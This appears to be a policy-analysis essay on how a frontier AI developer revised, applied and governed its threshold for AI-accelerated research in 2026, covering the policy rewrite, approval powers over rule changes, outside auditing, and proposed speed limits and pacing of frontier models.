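In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that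 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's argument was stronger. Suppose an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, which is modest compared with the ranges in the table. The chance that the true figure is at least 2 is then about 46%. Anthropic had reason to put the chance lower because it thought the estimate was too high, but "not yet" suggests more confidence than anyone could have had. Under the rule Anthropic followed until February, this much doubt would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

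The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect, so METR's view that they might already have crossed the threshold holds even under the stricter July conditions. METR could consistently also agree that the catastrophic risk was low, because Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning that a model can reach well before it becomes likely to cause a disaster.

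Anthropic's own account had changed by November. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told investors, in the registration document for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk in such a document, so "may" covers a wide range of probabilities. Still, "imminently" is a large change from "not yet", and investors learned of it at about the same time as people who follow the safety policy.

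Cotra went further, concluding from her reading of METR's public assessment and the July policy that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her conclusion follows if one compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, because METR's best estimate is that the current pace is about twice as fast.

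The policy's other comparison leads to a different result. If we take METR's figures at face value, the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have risen to 1.2. Progress is therefore 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67 times as fast as expected without AI, which is short of the threshold of 2. To reach it, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old one, which is inside METR's interval but well above its best estimate. This calculation relies on a tentative guess about the 80%, and METR did not offer it as a verdict on the threshold.

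On these figures, the July revision did not change the result, despite its suspicious timing. The comparison under which the current pace falls short of the threshold dates from April, when Anthropic told readers that it was not changing anything significant. The February wording used a fixed reference period of 2018–2024, so the same progress would count as a doubling unless those years were faster than METR's baseline of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic could have replied that the February test concerned what a model could do and that some of the speed-up had other causes, but it would have had to argue this openly, against a reference that nobody could re-estimate.

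The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. If the company forecast that progress would reach 2.7 times the old pace within months, it would already satisfy that part of the test. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Auditors should therefore ask for Anthropic's forecasts as well as its measurements.

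### How much the fixed reference helped

The reference to a past pace was valuable because it gave Anthropic, METR and Cotra a common question with a numerical answer. When the pace approached double, outsiders could point out that "less than two" was a generous description. If Anthropic had promised only to report whether each model sped up research more than the last one did, each increase could have looked modest and no one could have said that a limit was near.

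Anthropic did much less to protect the threshold itself. It changed the wording three times between February and July 2026. Two of the changes raised the threshold, and the other could have raised or lowered it. The reasons were understandable, and two of them addressed real ambiguities. But Anthropic did not justify any of the changes by showing that faster research was less dangerous than it had thought. It made them as its models approached the threshold, which is when a company has the strongest motive to choose the more convenient wording.

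A simpler threshold might have needed fewer revisions. Anthropic admitted in July that its threshold had proved difficult to turn into a workable test. "Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year" is crude, and it can count progress unrelated to automation. But that error would have led to an unnecessary review, which is a small drawback for an early warning. The later versions more accurately describe what Anthropic fears, but they are harder for anyone outside the company to apply.

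The consequences of reaching the threshold have also shrunk. In 2023, if a model reached the autonomy limit, Anthropic had to have stronger security in place or stop scaling. Under version 3.4, a model that reaches the research threshold is classed as "highly capable", and if a risk report on it is heavily redacted, Anthropic must give at least one independent reviewer a nearly complete version and ask for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer can have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. This improves on the 2023 policy, which gave outsiders no comparable view of the evidence. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request a review without waiting for Anthropic to conclude that a model has reached the threshold.

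Anthropic recommends that a developer at this level show that not even a hostile government could steal or misuse its models, that no insider could cause a catastrophe with them, and that the models themselves do not have dangerous goals, but it does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Its commitments to delay apply only if it has a clear lead, or if it lags behind competitors that can all make a strong safety case. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" a pause. If neither condition applies, Anthropic could announce that AI had doubled the pace of its research, submit its report for review, and continue at the doubled pace without breaking its policy.

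## Changing a limit and deciding who may change it

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended stock-market filing but no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the material it redacted from METR's assessment.

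The same company therefore wrote the limit, reworded it three times in 2026, decided when it had reached that limit, and is now working out what follows. People who write limits for machines that nobody has built will get some of them wrong, and if changes were forbidden, a company stuck with a bad limit might learn to ignore it. Developers need a way to revise limits that makes any loosening visible.

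### Revising a limit in the open

The simplest safeguard is a single list of every change and waiver since the first version, with the original wording at the top. For example, if a developer starts with a 10% ceiling on the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, that ceiling stays at the top of the list even after it is changed.

| Entry in the list | Stated ceiling | Highest rate allowed on the original test |
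|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 10% | 10% |
| Managers raise the ceiling because cheaper equipment has raised everyone's scores | 12% | 12% |
| Testers exclude volunteers with laboratory experience, which cuts scores by a quarter | 12% | 16% |
| Managers let one model exceed the ceiling by a point | 12%, waived to 13% | 17.3% |

Each entry may be reasonable, and the last is only a one-point exception. But the company now accepts a model that would have scored 17% on the original test, and the stated ceiling doesn't show this because the company also changed the test.

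Anthropic has parts of such a list. It keeps a changelog and an archive of old goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of nonbinding safety goals. The archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. The record of its limits is less complete. The August risk report has a section on policy changes since the previous risk report, so the baseline moves with each report. The changelog also gives the least detail about the biggest revision. Anthropic itemized its October 2024 changes at length but gave the February 2026 rewrite two sentences and a link. The log offers marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions but none for the February 2026 rewrite.

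A list shows that a rule has changed, but not whether the change decided the outcome for a particular model. To find out, the developer has to judge the model by both the original and the new criteria. The old result need not be binding, and the developer can publish it with an explanation of why the new criterion is better. Feng and colleagues tried something similar in simulation when they tested each software update against every approved version. Anthropic did a limited version in 2024, when it kept its old replication threshold as a checkpoint. It has not published a verdict on the November determination under the February wording, so readers can't see how much that determination depends on the later changes. Someone has to maintain the old tests, however, and a saturated test will eventually flag every new model. The developer can then retire that test and record the retirement.

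A company that revises a limit after seeing a model's results can unintentionally fit the limit to the model. Drug regulators guard against this by expecting a company to set its margin before a trial begins. Anthropic's policy only requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a new limit can apply the day it is published. In 2024 the company also stopped specifying tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a real difficulty, and so is having some model under test nearly all the time, as large developers do. A workable compromise would be to apply stricter limits immediately and looser ones only to models whose training starts after the change.

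Finally, whoever wants to loosen a limit should have to show that the danger is smaller than people thought, not just that the rule is burdensome. Anthropic has adopted this principle for its Roadmap, where it says it will try to avoid weakening a goal simply because it can't achieve it, but it has no equivalent rule for its thresholds. Under this burden of proof, a limit set too strictly will last longer than it should. A waiver that expires on a fixed date and goes on the list can deal with urgent cases.

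### The February 2026 rewrite

These safeguards suit a company that wants to keep its limit and correct it. Anthropic had described its 2025 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026 it went beyond correcting the policy and dropped that promise in version 3.0. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do.

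Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a second reason a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, so its staff had reason not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that a company may spend a long time unable either to show that its models are safe or to convince anyone that they are dangerous, and that a lone pause during that time might look like a false alarm and encourage rivals.

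The point about incentives is the best argument for the rewrite, and it applies to any absolute limit. If crossing a limit has drastic consequences, people are under pressure to interpret the evidence as showing that it hasn't been crossed. The November determination gives the argument some support, because Anthropic declared a threshold crossed once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But it made the declaration in a filing to investors, and securities law punishes companies for leaving out serious risks, so the new policy may be only part of the reason for the declaration.

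Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably as they studied it. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and its risk reports cover models that only staff use, which no other leading company's reports did in a structured way. Williams and Freund concluded that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honor. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

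Critics object that Anthropic let people believe its promise was binding. Anthropic answers that the promise always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund give the clause as one reason they worry less than others do. But the clause had become broader over time. In 2023 it covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic extended it to any developer that was passing one of its thresholds, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026 the exception has been the default. Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and promises stronger protection only if its rivals have it or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. The rewrite looks like a clarification when compared with the 2024 policy, but it reverses the 2023 policy. Barkett and colleagues expected drift to look like this, with exceptions for competition becoming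 entrenched.

Anthropic announced the main change in the rewrite and argued for it, so this was not drift in the usual sense. Smaller changes got less attention. Williams and Freund noticed that the policy had dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without explanation. There may be a good explanation, but a complete list of changes would have had to include it.

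### Who can say no

Whether anyone demands an explanation for changing a limit depends on who has to approve the change. Under Anthropic's current policy, the people with power over a scale-up are different from those with power over the rules that govern it.

| Body | Decision to go ahead with a model | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Make it | Propose it |
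| Board | Must approve if the case leans heavily on rivals' models; otherwise informed | Approves it |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Same as the board; can also request an outside review | Consulted |
| Outside reviewers | Publish comments | No formal role |
| Staff | Comment on draft risk reports; report breaches | No formal role |

The Trust can block a risk report that relies heavily on comparison with rivals, but it can't block changes to the rules on what a report must show. The power to block rule changes would do more to resist drift, because a changed rule affects every later model. It would be better to let either the board or the Trust tighten a limit alone, but require both to agree to loosen one.

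The Trust may also be weaker than the table suggests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's share structure that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can, together with employees, overrule the Trust. OpenAI's board has a clearer power to reverse its chief executive's decisions, but a board that meets occasionally depends on what executives tell it.

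Outside evaluators know more but can't stop anything. For its autumn assessment, METR negotiated the right to disclose when Anthropic had redacted its findings and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. This is useful because readers at least know where the gaps are. Anthropic also commissions a compliance review roughly once a year, but it covers procedures, not outcomes. The company could weaken every limit in its policy and still pass, as long as the board approved each change and the changelog recorded it.

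Auditing is about to become more common. In September 2026 several leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House said in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. They could start by reconstructing the list of changes and waivers that the companies haven't kept.

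Only a regulator can refuse permission to a company that controls its own policy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses when a plant's operator asks for a change that would add too much risk. But regulators can also drift, as the Food and Drug Administration did with its temporary exception for high-risk devices. Moving a limit into law makes it harder for a company to change quietly, but the regulator then needs its own public list of changes.

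### Speed limits and a delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for outside control of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic already has embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

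The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that this would add a total delay of 84 days (6 × 14) if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop and nothing advances during each wait. He thinks a company on course to build such an AI should stop unconditionally, even if its rivals continue.

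If a company finishes a new leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait lets its researchers use the newest model for 76 of every 90 days. With a 90-day wait, they always work with the previous generation, which breaks the immediate loop in which each model helps to build the next. Either wait limits the rate of progress but sets no final level. Because the rule is triggered by a comparison between models, the law would need to require comparing each model with the last one that had served a waiting period, not the last one released.

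Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to pace AI development more generally: limiting the computation companies spend on AI research, and blocking new models until matching safeguards exist. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. It is also closer to an absolute limit, since a company would have to show that the safeguards exist before going ahead. A federal agency, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

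This partly answers a complaint about Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while running the company in the lead. An agency with real power would settle the question, but until Congress acts, Anthropic sets its own pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. He is less persuaded by Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry by example. Amodei admits that the strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and staying ahead speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz also considers the example Anthropic sets badly inadequate.

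Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. It paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also restricted staff use of one model while it improved monitoring. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial".

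Accounts differ on what the six weeks apply to. Johnson describes a delayed release, while Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse but lets the company keep building on the model internally, whereas delaying pretraining holds back the next model.

On either account, Anthropic found that its safeguards fell short of its standard and held something back. This seems to have done the company little harm so far. Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Amodei said the delay could be extended if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the decision depends on progress as well as the date. But the people who will judge that progress also want to proceed. Anthropic could let others check the January decision by publishing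 now how often it will allow attackers to get past the new classifiers.

### A careful project with no rival

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That worry would disappear if a treaty or a long technical lead gave one careful project a monopoly. But the project's managers would still feel pressure to keep scaling, just as NASA's managers felt pressure to keep launching when no other shuttle competed with theirs.

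Some of the pressure would be financial. By Mowshowitz's reading of its October filing, Anthropic had committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and chips cost money even while a safety review is unfinished. Some would come from admirable ambition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. Someone who believes AI will cure most major diseases has a reason to hurry even without rivals, because each month of review can seem to cause avoidable deaths.

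The wish to make AI safe can also create pressure to scale. Researchers may need a stronger model before they can study how it deceives people or how to control it. Anthropic's policy lists the ability to contribute to safety research among the possible benefits of advancing the frontier. The argument is often sound, but a project can repeat it at every level, because there is always a stronger model that nobody has studied.

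Suppose a project plans ten more scale-ups, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 9.6%. If experiments on the next model would halve the risk of each of the remaining nine, the total falls to about 5.4%. The next step therefore counts as a safety measure only if the other nine are going to happen anyway. If the project could stop now, the next step would raise its risk from zero to 1%. When rivals are going to build the stronger models anyway, studying them early may be worth that risk. A monopoly can't use this argument, because nobody will face the dangers of the next model unless the project builds it. It has to justify the step by the benefits it expects from stronger AI.

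A team that still wants to build a model for research should first state what question the model is meant to answer and why the team's existing models can't answer it. The team should also use the new model only for experiments on that question, and say what result would end the series. Otherwise the research model will probably become the next reference point for release.

Anthropic's commitment to delay if it is clearly ahead, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, is the closest thing to a rule for this situation in the policies discussed here. The commitment applies if Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. The November determination arguably meets the first condition, since it rests on models that Anthropic expects to build.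 The second is much harder to meet because Anthropic rarely knows what its rivals are about to finish, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether such commitments apply.

The standard of proof also favors going ahead. The duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead, but it ends as soon as the company no longer believes its lead is significant. Under a stricter version, the duty would apply unless Anthropic could show that a rival was close.

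A company with a true monopoly would never lose its lead, and the outcome would depend on who judged its safety argument. Under the current policy, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would judge it, because a company without competitors would never need to make the argument that requires approval from the board and the Trust.
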